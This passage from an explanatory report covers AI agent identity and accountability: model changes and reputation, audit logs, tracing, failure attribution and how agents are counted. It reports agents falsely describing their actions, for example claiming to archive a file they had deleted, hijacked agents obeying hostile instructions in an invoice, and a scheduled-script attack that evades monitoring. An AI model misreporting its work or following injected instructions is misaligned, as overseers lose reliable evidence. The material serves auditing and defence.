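The end of a login session needs a separate rule. When Alice logs out in the evening, she might expect her assistant to finish sorting issues overnight, or she might expect it to stop. A company can ask her which she wants when she first approves the access, and set an end date that applies whether or not she is logged in. Agents that act on their own authority are easier to overlook, because their tokens aren't tied to a user whose departure would prompt a review. Norwick needs to record an owner for each of these agents and run a check whenever an owner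 leaves.

### What each event means for an agent's identity

The table compares the virtual machine rules with the three ways of identifying an agent. Where a design has no explicit rule, the entry is an inference from how the design works.

| Event | Virtual machine's generation number | Attester assigns the identifier | Key is the identity | Witnessed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and resume | Stays the same | Same agent | Same agent if it still has the key | Same agent, and a seal can show that its memory is unchanged |
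| Move to another machine | Stays the same in a live migration | Same agent, even with a new key | Same agent only if it can still use the key | Same agent, with any key change in the log |
| Restart with empty memory | Stays the same after a reboot | The attester decides whether the old instance has ended | Same agent | Same key, but the sealed memory is missing |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Changes | Same agent, but it needs a branch identifier | Same agent | Same key, but the memory matches an older seal |
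| Planned key change | Not affected | Same agent | New key, which can be derived from the old one | Same agent, with the change in the log |
| Lost key | Not affected | Same agent with a new key and new tokens | Nobody can act as the agent without a recovery method | Same agent only if the log already named a recovery authority |
| Stolen key | Not affected | Same agent with a new key | The thief can act as the agent | Signatures after revocation are invalid, and earlier ones may be the thief's |
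| Copy | Changes | Each running copy needs its own identifier | All copies are the same agent | No explicit rule |
| Departure of the person who authorised it | Not affected | Same agent, but it needs a new grant | Same agent, and the key doesn't show the change | Same agent, and the log shows the change only if someone records it |

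## Should identity and reputation survive a change of model?

Suppose Norwick's motor claims assessor has ordered 1,000 repair payments without a mistake, so the bank now pays its smaller orders without a second check. Norwick then replaces the model behind the assessor with a cheaper one. The company, duties, accounts, instructions and identifier stay the same, but the new model made none of those 1,000 decisions. The bank can still use the record to establish who is responsible for a bad payment, but the record may no longer predict how likely the assessor is to order one.

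Operators can't avoid the problem by keeping one model forever. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) points out that vendors retire models on published schedules. Customers must then move to a successor or lose access.

### How much behaviour changes with the model

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, changed an agent's model while keeping its role description, memories and rules fixed. They asked each of three open-weight models how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a multiple-choice compliance decision from one of 12 regulated fields, and then challenged its choice. After the challenge, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Restarting the same model made no measurable difference.

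A switch from Gemma to GLM would more than double the rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Kang and colleagues found no significant gap between DeepSeek and GLM and conclude that switching between those two models preserves the agent's identity. That conclusion is too strong, because each rate comes from about 480 runs and the margin of error allows a difference of up to 3.5 points.

The models' promises did not predict their behavior, because every model expressed strong or absolute commitment to the rules in every run, including the runs in which it later broke them. There was also no measurable difference when an added note told the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not.

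Average scores can also hide changes on individual questions. Xu and Wu put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. The success rate changed reliably by at least 20 percentage points on between 12% and 24% of questions, depending on the upgrade and the benchmark. Every comparison included both gains and losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the average on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but results were reliably worse on 6% of the questions.

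On instruction-following, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking but only 0.04 points below it when the marking ignored small differences in layout, so most of the decline came from formatting. A person might not notice such a change, but a bank's software could reject a payment order because of it. The study tested the models on single questions rather than as agents, and it deliberately chose benchmarks on which they often gave inconsistent results, so results on easier work would probably change less.

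Memory can carry some behaviour across a change of model. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one model takes over from another partway through a series of linked tasks. On shopping tasks, a small model that inherited a larger one's history scored about 35 points higher than it did with its own, and it copied the larger model's habit of writing detailed search queries. A large model that inherited a small one's history also copied its habits, checking its work less often and doing worse. Replacing the history with summaries reduced the copying, which helped large models that took over from small ones but removed much of the small model's gain.

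At Norwick, a week-old injury claims agent might therefore keep some of its old habits after the switch, while a photo reader that starts with an empty history would keep none. The new model must also be able to use the old notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a memory migration, by testing the new model on the old memory store and keeping the source history in case the notes need rebuilding. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of that study, memories in a fixed format transferred reliably, but with compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which.

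### Three views of what a new model does to an agent

Some designs tie an agent's identity to its operator and role. A policyholder has a contract with Norwick, whichever model Norwick uses, and unfinished payments, complaints and blocks need a name that lasts. An agent may also use several models for one task, so there is no single model to tie its name to. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* likewise states that neither the model nor the software around it is essential to a lasting agent's identity. But it defines continuity in terms of the agent's lineage, state, code and authority, so an agent could meet all of its conditions after a change of model and still pay claims differently.

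The opposite view is that a new model makes a new agent. A reputation is useful because it helps predict how an agent will behave, and the model it was based on has been replaced. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers with one part for the system and one for the instance, and say the system part should change whenever the underlying model does. ChatGPT on GPT-4 would therefore be a different system from ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. A fine-tuned system, whose model has been trained further on new examples, would also get a new system identifier, with a link to the old one. A service that can't follow the link would treat the system as new, as it would a reloaded session.

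This rule is hard to apply to agents that never stop learning. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which covers agents with physical bodies, such as robots, observes that a registered name then outlasts the thing it named. If every update made a new agent, a robot that learned each night would never have a record longer than a day. The paper finds that no existing mechanism defines an identity that survives continual learning.

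A compromise is to keep the identifier, record the model version and make the agent earn some of its trust again. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a trust system in which changing the model behind an agent's listing cancels earlier evidence about the agent's performance and triggers new checks. Evidence also loses value with age. Complaints about last week's payments would still reach Norwick, but the bank wouldn't use the old model's results to judge the new one. However, somebody has to report the change, and the operator benefits from not reporting it.

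### What current registries do

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for listing agents on a public blockchain, comes closest to the first view. Customers' ratings attach to a permanent agent ID, and the required registration file has no field for the model. Norwick could replace its model without updating the registry and keep every rating.

The ratings can also survive a change of operator, because the ID is a token that its owner can transfer to somebody else. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain that a transfer clears the agent's payment address but doesn't change the ID to which the ratings belong. A reputation in this registry can therefore describe neither the current operator nor the current model.

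Many of the ratings are poor evidence even before an agent's model changes. Xiong and colleagues studied the standard on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found that fabricating or destroying a reputation cost a median of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as fake accounts acting together. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no valid feedback left. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks, which could include retesting an agent after an upgrade, but the registry was not operating on these chains by 13 May.

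The Agent Record, the public log described earlier, ties an agent's history to its keys, so a new model with the same keys inherits that history. It also forbids registries from publishing a single reputation score, so a service has to read the individual signed statements about an agent and decide which still apply.

### The model claim in an access token

McGuinness's draft fits the compromise, because it keeps an instance's identifier stable and lets the attester add the model's name and version. Alice's assistant, sess-9f2c, runs atlas 7.3. The project tracker can require version 7 or later for editing issues and give agents with older models read-only access. This rule assumes that newer versions are better at the task, but Xu and Wu found that this isn't always true.

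The claim names only the main model configured for the instance, so it remains correct when the platform sends individual steps to other models, for example when atlas is unavailable. Changing the main model outdates the attester's earlier evidence, and the attester must issue fresh evidence before the instance gets another token. The authorization server can't detect a platform that breaks this rule.

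Even a platform that follows the rule leaves old tokens in circulation. In Alice's example, the assertion lasts 300 seconds and the token 1,800. The longest delays are as follows:

- **The platform follows the rule.** If it changes the model just after the server issues a token, the token shows the old model for up to 30 minutes.
- **The platform wrongly uses an old assertion.** If it changes the model just after signing an assertion and the instance uses that assertion at the last moment, the old model's name can remain for 5 + 30 = 35 minutes.
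- **The server renews tokens from stored data.** Each new token repeats the original model's name. If the last renewal comes eight hours after the change, the wrong name can remain for eight and a half hours.
- **The platform wrongly uses an old client attestation.** An attestation that is valid for 24 hours could extend the delay to 24 and a half hours.

McGuinness recommends fresh evidence at every renewal and token lifetimes that are short compared with the time between upgrades. If Norwick changes its main model every few months, a 30-minute delay in updating the token hardly affects its reputation. Steps that go to other models are a bigger problem. A weaker backup model could order a payment while the token correctly named atlas as the main model, and the bank couldn't tell that the backup had ordered it.

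The claim is also optional, the authorization server decides whether to show it to services, and the draft has no common list of model names. When a platform is its own attester, the claim is only the platform's statement about itself.

### Free names and valuable records

If a change of model creates a new agent, an operator with a bad record has an incentive to change models to discard that record. Economists call this the problem of cheap pseudonyms. Services then have reason to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

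If a name survives every change, a good record becomes an asset that its owner can sell or use up. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice. They separate an agent's average score from the depth of the record behind it, and assume that both bring in business. Each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals some of the money it is handling and starts again with a damaged reputation. The immediate payoff from stealing is

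(share it can steal − stake it forfeits) × money handled − cost of starting again,

where the stake is a deposit, set as a share of the money handled, that the agent loses if it cheats.

Suppose an agent handles $10,000 a week for a 5% fee, could steal 60% of one week's money, and can start again for $100. Stealing brings in $5,900, compared with $500 for an honest week. If the agent then earns nothing until its business recovers, stealing is more profitable if recovery takes less than about 11 weeks. If the agent also forfeits a stake worth 50% of a week's money, stealing brings in only $900 and is more profitable only if recovery takes less than a week. But a stake ties up money, which makes honest work less profitable, as Gatta and colleagues also note.

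In this model, a better reputation gives the agent more future income to lose, and also lets it steal more at once. An operator who doesn't want to steal can exploit a good record more slowly by replacing a careful model with a cheap one. Each period's feedback is averaged with the existing score, so bad service lowers the score only gradually, and the agent keeps getting business in the meantime.

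### An agent with 1,000 good transactions

Suppose the new model behind Norwick's motor claims assessor makes a mistake in 5% of payments. After 100 payments and five mistakes, the bank would see the following:

| Treatment of the old record | Just after the change | After 100 more payments | How an operator could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record follows the operator | 1,000 correct out of 1,000 | 1,095 out of 1,100, or 99.5% | Earn trust with a good model, then use a cheap one |
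| A new model starts a new record | No record | 95 out of 100, or 95% | Change models to discard a bad record |
| Each old payment counts as one tenth of a payment | 100 out of 100 | 195 out of 200, or 97.5% | Hide the change of model |
| The service sees both records | 1,000 out of 1,000 for Norwick, none for the new model | 99.5% for Norwick, 95% for the new model | Hide the change of model |

If Norwick keeps a single record when its model changes, its success rate doesn't fall below 99% until the new model has made more than 250 payments, about 12 of them wrong. Showing each model's record separately reveals the problem much sooner, and the bank doesn't have to choose an arbitrary weight for the old model's record.

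Resetting an agent's record when its model changes is unfair to an operator whose new model is just as good. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, the new model would need to make 299 payments in a row without a mistake. Norwick's motor deployment, which handles about 333 sessions a day, could make that many payments in roughly a day, although some mistakes might take weeks to discover. A small firm that makes ten payments a week would need seven months. Strict resets therefore favour large operators, and a small firm might put off a useful upgrade to protect its record.

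It seems best to treat good and bad records differently. Norwick's past failures should stay visible after a change of model, since otherwise it could erase them by switching. Its past successes should count for less until the new model has its own results. The bank could keep accepting the assessor's identifier but again require a second check on its payments, then drop that check as the new record grows. If Norwick changed the model because the old one was faulty, recording the new model's results separately would let it show the improvement.

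### Changes to instructions, tools and memory

A rule that applies only when the model changes would miss other changes of similar size. When Kang and colleagues removed the role description and memories but kept the task's rules, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, a bigger drop than any of their model changes caused. The same removal had no significant effect on GLM or DeepSeek, so a service can't assume that a given edit matters equally for every model. Tools and shared notes can also change behavior, as the false note about a garage did at Norwick.

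McGuinness's draft has claims for the platform, the model and the computing environment, but none for instructions, tools or memory. Norwick could publish a hash of its instructions, much as the Agent Record does for memory, and the bank could detect a change without reading them. But the hash would change whether Norwick corrected a spelling mistake or added an order to reject more claims, so the bank would still have to ask what had changed. A matching hash also wouldn't prove that the agent had used those instructions. A hash of memory is even less informative here, because an agent's memory is supposed to change as it works.

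Hardware evidence could help if Norwick ran an open-weight model on its own machines, because the evidence could cover both the model file and the instructions. If a vendor runs the model, Norwick's hardware can show at most which service its software called, and the vendor would have to confirm which version answered. A list of approved tools has the same limitation, because a company can change how its tool works without changing the tool's name or address.

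Since a service can't verify all of these inputs, it also needs to test what the agent does. Kang and colleagues recommend running the old and new versions on the same realistic scenarios and scoring their decisions rather than their promises. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a running agent and link the results to its ID. A bank would need about 750 test cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 3% to 6%. It might run that many for a major insurer, but a garage couldn't do so for every insurer it deals with. Most services would have to share an independent tester's results, and the tester would still have to rely on operators to report changes or repeat its tests at intervals.

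## Can logs show which instance acted?

After a file disappears or a wrong payment goes out, an investigator has to trace the damage to one of the 24,000 instances that Norwick ran that day. The evidence is spread across records that different programs wrote for different purposes, and many of those records don't identify an instance.

### How a trace follows one request

When the main agent on the car-door claim asks a sub-agent to check the garage's estimate, the work may involve a model provider, a document store and a database, each with its own log. Distributed tracing joins these records:

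1. The first program creates a random trace identifier for the whole request.
2. Each program records its part of the work as a span, which has a name, a start time, an end time and its own random identifier.
3. When one program calls another, it sends the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span, usually in a header of the web request.
4. The second program records its own span under the same trace identifier and names the first program's span as the parent.
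5. All the programs send their finished spans to a collector, which assembles them into a tree.

Part of the tree for the car-door claim might look like this:

```
invoke_agent motor-claims           14:02:11.0
  invoke_agent estimate-checker     14:06:58.3
    chat (call to the model)        14:07:02.6
    execute_tool delete_file        14:07:29.8
```

The tree resembles an actor chain, but it only shows which call led to which and doesn't show whose permission an agent was using. It is also easier to falsify than an actor chain, because a program can write any trace or parent identifier into its spans and nobody checks those identifiers.

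### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many tracing tools share. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the things agents do. As the database company Greptime (2026) explains, there is one type of span for creating an agent and another for invoking it, and the second type distinguishes a remote agent from one running in the same program. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models.

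Much of the information an investigator would want is optional under the conventions. Software adds the agent's name, its ID and a conversation identifier only when it has them. It leaves out prompts, model replies and the details of tool calls unless the operator chooses to record them. A trace can therefore follow the conventions and still show only that an agent called "estimate-checker" used the tool "delete_file", without the name of the file.

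An agent ID may also identify a deployment rather than an instance. The IDs that hosted services assign usually do, as does Google's identifier. Both sets of conventions still have "Development" status, so they may change.

### Who deleted the garage's estimate?

Suppose the garage's estimate disappears from a document store that another company runs for Norwick. Each of the session's six agents has its own credential, and the investigator has four records:

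| Record | What it contains | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store's log | At 14:07:31.2, a request with token t-417 deleted "estimate.pdf" | The deletion happened under that token | Which agent held the token |
| Authorization server's token record | At 14:05, the server issued t-417 to the estimate checker, tied to its key, with the main agent as its parent | Whoever used t-417 had the estimate checker's key | Whether anyone had copied the key |
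| Trace | At 14:07:29.8, the estimate checker called "delete_file" during a task from the main agent | The order of the calls | Which file the call concerned |
| Estimate checker's transcript | The main agent asked it to remove a duplicate, and it replied that it had moved the file to the archive | What the model read and what it reported | Whether the report is true |

The first two records don't rely on the agent's own account, and they are enough to identify the estimate checker unless somebody had copied its key. The trace and the transcript help explain why it acted. The transcript is wrong about the archive, and the store's log is better evidence on that point because the store carried out the deletion.

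If all six agents had shared one credential, the store's log and the token record would lead only to the group. The trace shows that both the estimate checker and the agent that writes letters called "delete_file". The letter-writing agent made its call at 14:07:31.0 to remove a temporary file from its own disk. But the trace doesn't include file names, and the store's clock may differ from Norwick's by two seconds, so either call could match the deletion. The investigator could tell them apart if the store had logged the span identifier that came with the request. However, Norwick's own software supplied that identifier, so it would be weaker evidence than a token tied to one agent's key.

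Separate credentials don't help if the log omits the agents further up the delegation chain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the log records the agent that called an outside service but not the agent that delegated the task. It proposes measuring the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. Norwick could calculate that share for deletions and payments and fix any gaps before an incident.

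### Traces for debugging and logs for evidence

Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, since an engineer looking for a slow database can use any typical one. If Norwick kept 5% of its traces, it would have 200 of the day's 4,000 sessions, and a one in 20 chance of having the car-door claim. Some systems wait until a request has finished and keep every trace that contains an error, but that wouldn't help here because the deletion succeeded.

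Even a trace that Norwick keeps may have gaps, so a missing span is poor evidence that an agent did nothing. A program can crash before it sends its spans, and a tool without tracing records none. If a program fails to pass on the identifiers, the next program starts a new trace that appears unrelated.

Clock differences matter most when agents work in parallel. A parent agent's call must come before the work it started, whatever the clocks show, but there is no such rule for ordering the actions of two sub-agents running at the same time. Operators often delete traces after a few weeks, while a policyholder may dispute a claim a year later. Before the traces are deleted, an administrator with access to the trace store may be able to edit or remove a span without leaving any sign.

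An audit log has to include every consequential action, keep it for as long as a dispute may arise, and prevent the people and agents under investigation from rewriting it. In a draft from September 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe how several organisations could keep such a log together. Each party records its own part under a shared trace identifier, using four types of record:

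- Interaction records contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- Action records describe what happened at the point where a call took effect.
- Delegation records show who gave which authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records show each change in an agent's permissions, so that an auditor can work out what it was allowed to do at any moment.

If, at 14:06, Norwick had withdrawn the estimate checker's permission to delete files, the last type would show that the store accepted the request a minute after the permission ended.

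An auditing service separate from the agent signs the records, then registers them in a transparency log. Like the Agent Record, this log is one that nobody can rewrite without being detected. Records can also include hardware evidence about the software that produced them. The Linux Foundation has introduced a standard for such evidence, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*.

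As with the Agent Record's seals, an unaltered record can still be false. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on the outside service's own records to expose false ones. They acknowledge that this fails if the service refuses to record what happened or if the operators of all the parts collude.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

In a transcript, the software around the model records the tool calls and their results, while the model writes the explanations. These explanations come from the system under investigation and can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them. In Li's tests of retries, for example, agents that had duplicated an action usually reported only that they had completed the task.

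Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. They judged each run by the final state of the database rather than the conversation. Agents often failed without an error message and ended with a fluent reply. A second language model that read the conversations labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence in that verdict separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance.

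A hijacked agent's explanation is even weaker evidence, because the attacker's instructions may have shaped it. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but it can't give an outsider proof that would hold up against its operator's denial.

Better evidence comes from the point where an action takes effect. The document store can log the request it received, regardless of how the agent describes it. Norwick's proxy, which holds the agents' credentials, can do the same for every outside call, and it can identify the instance if each agent has its own channel. But neither can log a command that an agent runs on its own machine, so an agent that deletes a local file through a shell script might leave no record in either place.

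### Logging in the operating system

The operating system can record such commands, because programs can open files or make connections only through it. *AgentSight* (2025) observes agents from outside with eBPF, a Linux feature that safely runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. It captures the agent's messages to its model before they are encrypted, and the actions that follow, without changing the agent's code.

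AgentSight matches messages with actions by looking at which program started which, how close together in time events happened, and whether their text is similar. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats this. A compromised agent writes a malicious script and adds it to the computer's schedule. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which connects to the attacker. The agent didn't start the scheduler and may no longer be running.

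AgentLoupe connects the two events with a label:

1. It gives each new exchange with the model a label.
2. Any program the agent starts inherits the label.
3. When one of these programs writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file.
4. When the scheduler opens and runs the file, the label passes to the scheduler's process and then to the network connection.

The researchers tested AgentLoupe on this attack and on one in which an agent wrote a hostile instruction into a file and a later session followed the instruction. AgentLoupe traced both attacks to the original exchange. It slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8%. But two cases are little evidence of reliability, and the researchers haven't measured how often the labels produce false links or miss real ones. False links are a particular risk when many programs read the same file.

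The label also identifies an exchange with a model on one machine, so Norwick would need the attester's records to link it to an instance name that the garage or bank would recognise. System-level logging seems worthwhile for agents that can run arbitrary commands, but it would add little for a photo reader that can only call approved tools through a proxy.

### How copies merge two histories

Suppose Norwick forks the main agent partway through a trace. Both copies inherit the trace identifier and the current span, so the collector places their later work under the same parent. If the platform hasn't given them new names, their spans also appear to come from one agent. At 10:01 one copy reads an invoice that contains hostile instructions, and at 10:02 the other orders a payment. In the combined trace, the same agent appears to have read the instructions and obeyed them, although the copy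 that ordered the payment never opened the invoice.

The damage is greater if the copies also share the state of a random number generator, because they may then create the same span identifiers. A trace store might overwrite one copy's span with the other's, or attach later spans to the wrong parent.

A duplicate span identifier can also reveal an unrecorded copy. These identifiers are normally 64 bits long. If each of Norwick's instances recorded 50 spans, the day's total would be 1.2 million, and the chance that any two had the same identifier by accident would be about

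1,200,000² / (2 × 2⁶⁴) ≈ 0.00000004, or one in 25 million.

If two different spans share an identifier, the cause is almost certainly a copied generator or a software fault. A network error can also make a program send the same span twice, but then the contents match. The platform should reset the generators at the fork and add the new instance and branch identifiers to every later span.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes a method for cases in which no logs survive. Each agent uses a secret key to leave a statistical pattern in the text it generates, and an auditor with the keys can then work out which agent wrote which passage. This could help identify which agent wrote a disputed letter, but not which one deleted a file. Copying limits this method too, because two copies with the same key would leave the same pattern.

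### Who acted and who caused the failure

The estimate checker deleted the file because the main agent told it to remove a duplicate. The main agent had relied on a third agent, the document reader, which had wrongly reported that two different estimates were identical. The logs can show that the estimate checker acted, but finding the cause means judging what would have happened if one of the agents had acted differently.

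Researchers define the cause of a failure in different ways, which give different answers in this case. One common definition picks the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed, which here is the document reader's report. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also consider each agent's role. If a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake, they attribute the failure to the step where that agent should have caught it. Under their rule, the estimate checker would be responsible if Norwick had told it to compare files before deleting any.

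Sometimes the cause isn't an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples such as out-of-date search results and two parts of a system with authority to change the same data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. It also separates who authorised an action from which agent caused the outcome. At Norwick, a manager may have approved the permission to delete files without causing this deletion.

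### How accurately can software find the faulty step?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) began research on automating this search with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each, and asked language models to find them. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Their benchmark, Who&When, is still widely used.

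Later work improved both the logs and the methods. Chen and colleagues recorded 220 failures, including everything each agent received and produced. Removing the inputs and the description of the system cut accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 30% to 17%. Letting the software rerun parts of a task raised accuracy only slightly, from 30% to 33%. Before discussion, agreement on the step among the people who labelled the failures was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

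Newer models are better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than the step that caused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When's longer logs, which average 29 steps. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of cases but the right step in only 35.7%. The test used only 28 logs, so a single case changes a score by almost four points.

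Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) achieved the best result on the full Who&When benchmark in *DeFA*. Their software first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one case, an agent retrieved a table ranking films, a second agent overlooked one of the films, and the final answer was five instead of six. The software correctly traced the error to the second agent's reading of the table.

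| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 220 with full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | The same 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | All 184 in Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | 300 from Who&When Pro | 85.4%, scored on 89 | 80.3% |

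The result in the last row is from Who&When Pro, an easier test than Who&When, so the method may be further from practical use than it looks. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro's creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. This makes the cause of each failure certain, but the inserted errors can be easy to spot. When Deng and colleagues gave a model the whole log and asked for the faulty step, it was right in 17.9% of cases on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro.

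*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the agent systems in Pro. A simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. When extra reasoning text appeared after the error, models trained on one system's labels lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while general-purpose models lost at most nine. Deng and colleagues used general-purpose models, so their result may not depend on clues in the wording, but it is a poor guide to failures that arise naturally.

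Many natural failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found only 66 (11.1%) in which some action had made success impossible. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have finished. Labels for such runs tend to be placed at the end by convention, and a rule that always named the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the data.

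A rerun can test a proposed cause more directly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that any claim about such a cause requires a rerun. Norwick could correct the document reader's report in a test environment, run the rest of the session several times, and count how often the estimate checker still deleted the file.

These accuracy figures don't measure whether a log names the right instance. The methods choose a step and take the agent's name from the log, so even a method that always chose the right step couldn't tell which of two copies with the same name had acted. For now, the methods are most useful for suggesting where a person should look first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the software's proposal separately from the conclusion that a person has signed.

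### Where a shared format stands

Norwick, the garage and the bank have no common format for exchanging audit records about agents. In May 2026, Kühlewind proposed an IETF session on the problem, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF declined the request in July but held a "birds of a feather" session in San Francisco in November. It uses these meetings to discuss whether a subject needs a working group.

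The IETF agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, three use cases and a possible charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions, so the meeting was about whether to start the work and what it should include. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is still an individual draft, which expires in March 2027 unless renewed. Its field names are placeholders, and it lists the formats for all four types of record as possible work. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest building on the headers that carry trace identifiers today, which would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions.

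Even a finished format might not identify instances, because the draft names agents with the same kind of identifier that Rosomakho and Salowey use, which can cover one running copy or many. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that another session at the November meeting discussed this confusion between a piece of software and one running instance of it.

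### What a complete log reveals

A shared trace identifier poses the same privacy risk as a long-lived instance identifier. Flanagan points out that an agent's records may reveal a person's purpose as well as their actions. A browsing history might show that somebody visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions might show that the person has a medical condition and is flying to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

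Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to reduce the exposure. The shared log can hold a hash of a conversation instead of the text, which stays in a store with restricted access. A platform can encrypt the trace identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or use a different identifier with each service. With either change to the identifier, the garage and the bank would need the auditor to investigate a faulty agent together.

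Hashing doesn't always hide a message, because anyone can hash a short, predictable one such as "claim denied" and compare the result with the logged hash. To prevent this, Norwick would have to add a secret random value to the message before hashing it. The entry would still show that an interaction took place and when. A trace that continues across companies also shows roughly how large the whole task was.

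Norwick could log the instance, its parent, the action and the time for each deletion, payment and change of permission, and keep these short entries for years. It could delete most prompts and documents much sooner. If the entry for an injury claim contains a hash of the medical report instead of the report itself, Norwick can later erase the report without altering the log.

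## How many AI agents are there, and what is being counted?

Norwick could truthfully report 3 agents (its designs), 12 (its deployments), 125 (the instances running at an average moment) or 24,000 (the instances it starts in a day). Published totals vary in the same way, and many have no stated unit.

### Six quantities reported as numbers of agents

| Quantity | What counts as one | Norwick's total |
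|---|---|---|
| Products or designs | An agent class, however many copies of it run | 3 |
| Registered identities | An entry in a directory or authorization server | 1 with today's single registration, 12 with one for each deployment |
| Deployments | One installation for one purpose | 12 |
| Agents active in a period | A deployment or instance that did some work in that period | 12 deployments or 24,000 instances in a day |
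| Instances running at once | One running agent at a given moment | About 125 on average |
| Runs completed | One finished piece of work | 4,000 sessions or 24,000 instance runs a day |

If agents are short-lived, the number counted as active depends on the length of the period. Over a year, Norwick still has 12 active deployments but nearly 8.8 million active instances.

Agents built into other software are especially hard to count. Suppose a software company adds a sales agent to a product that 10,000 firms use, each with 50 employees. The company could report one agent, 10,000 (one per firm) or 500,000 (one per employee), even if nobody has used the agent yet.

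### From a daily total to the number running

A standard result from the study of queues, known as Little's law, connects the number of agents started with the number running:

average number running = arrival rate × average duration

The law holds over any long period in which the number running doesn't keep growing. Suppose Norwick's main agents run for 30 minutes on average and its sub-agents for three. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the averages are

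- main agents: 4,000 / 1,440 × 30 ≈ 83
- sub-agents: 20,000 / 1,440 × 3 ≈ 42

or about 125 in total. If all the work arrived and finished within eight hours, the average during those hours would be 375, and the average for the rest of the day would be zero.

The number of instances running at once depends as much on how long each one runs as on how often new ones start. If a slower model made each sub-agent take six minutes instead of three, Norwick would have about 167 instances running, even though it started no more agents and handled no more claims.

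Paused agents need a separate count. If one in ten of Norwick's main agents waits 12 hours for a photograph, Norwick has an average of 400 per day × 0.5 days = 200 paused agents. Adding the 125 agents that are using a processor gives 325 in existence.

### A rule against double counting

An agent that is copied, paused or rolled back can easily enter a total twice. A consistent set of counts would treat events on the car-door claim as follows:

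| Event | Deployments | Instances started | Instances running | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent starts a photo reader | No change | +1 | +1 until it finishes | No change |
| The platform pauses the main agent and resumes it | No change | No change | −1 during the pause | No change |
| The platform starts a forked copy beside the original | No change | +1 | +1 | No change if both work on the same claim |
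| The agent retries a payment request | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| An engineer rolls the agent back and reruns an hour's work | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| The main agent crashes and a new instance replaces it | No change | +1 | No change once the replacement starts | No change |

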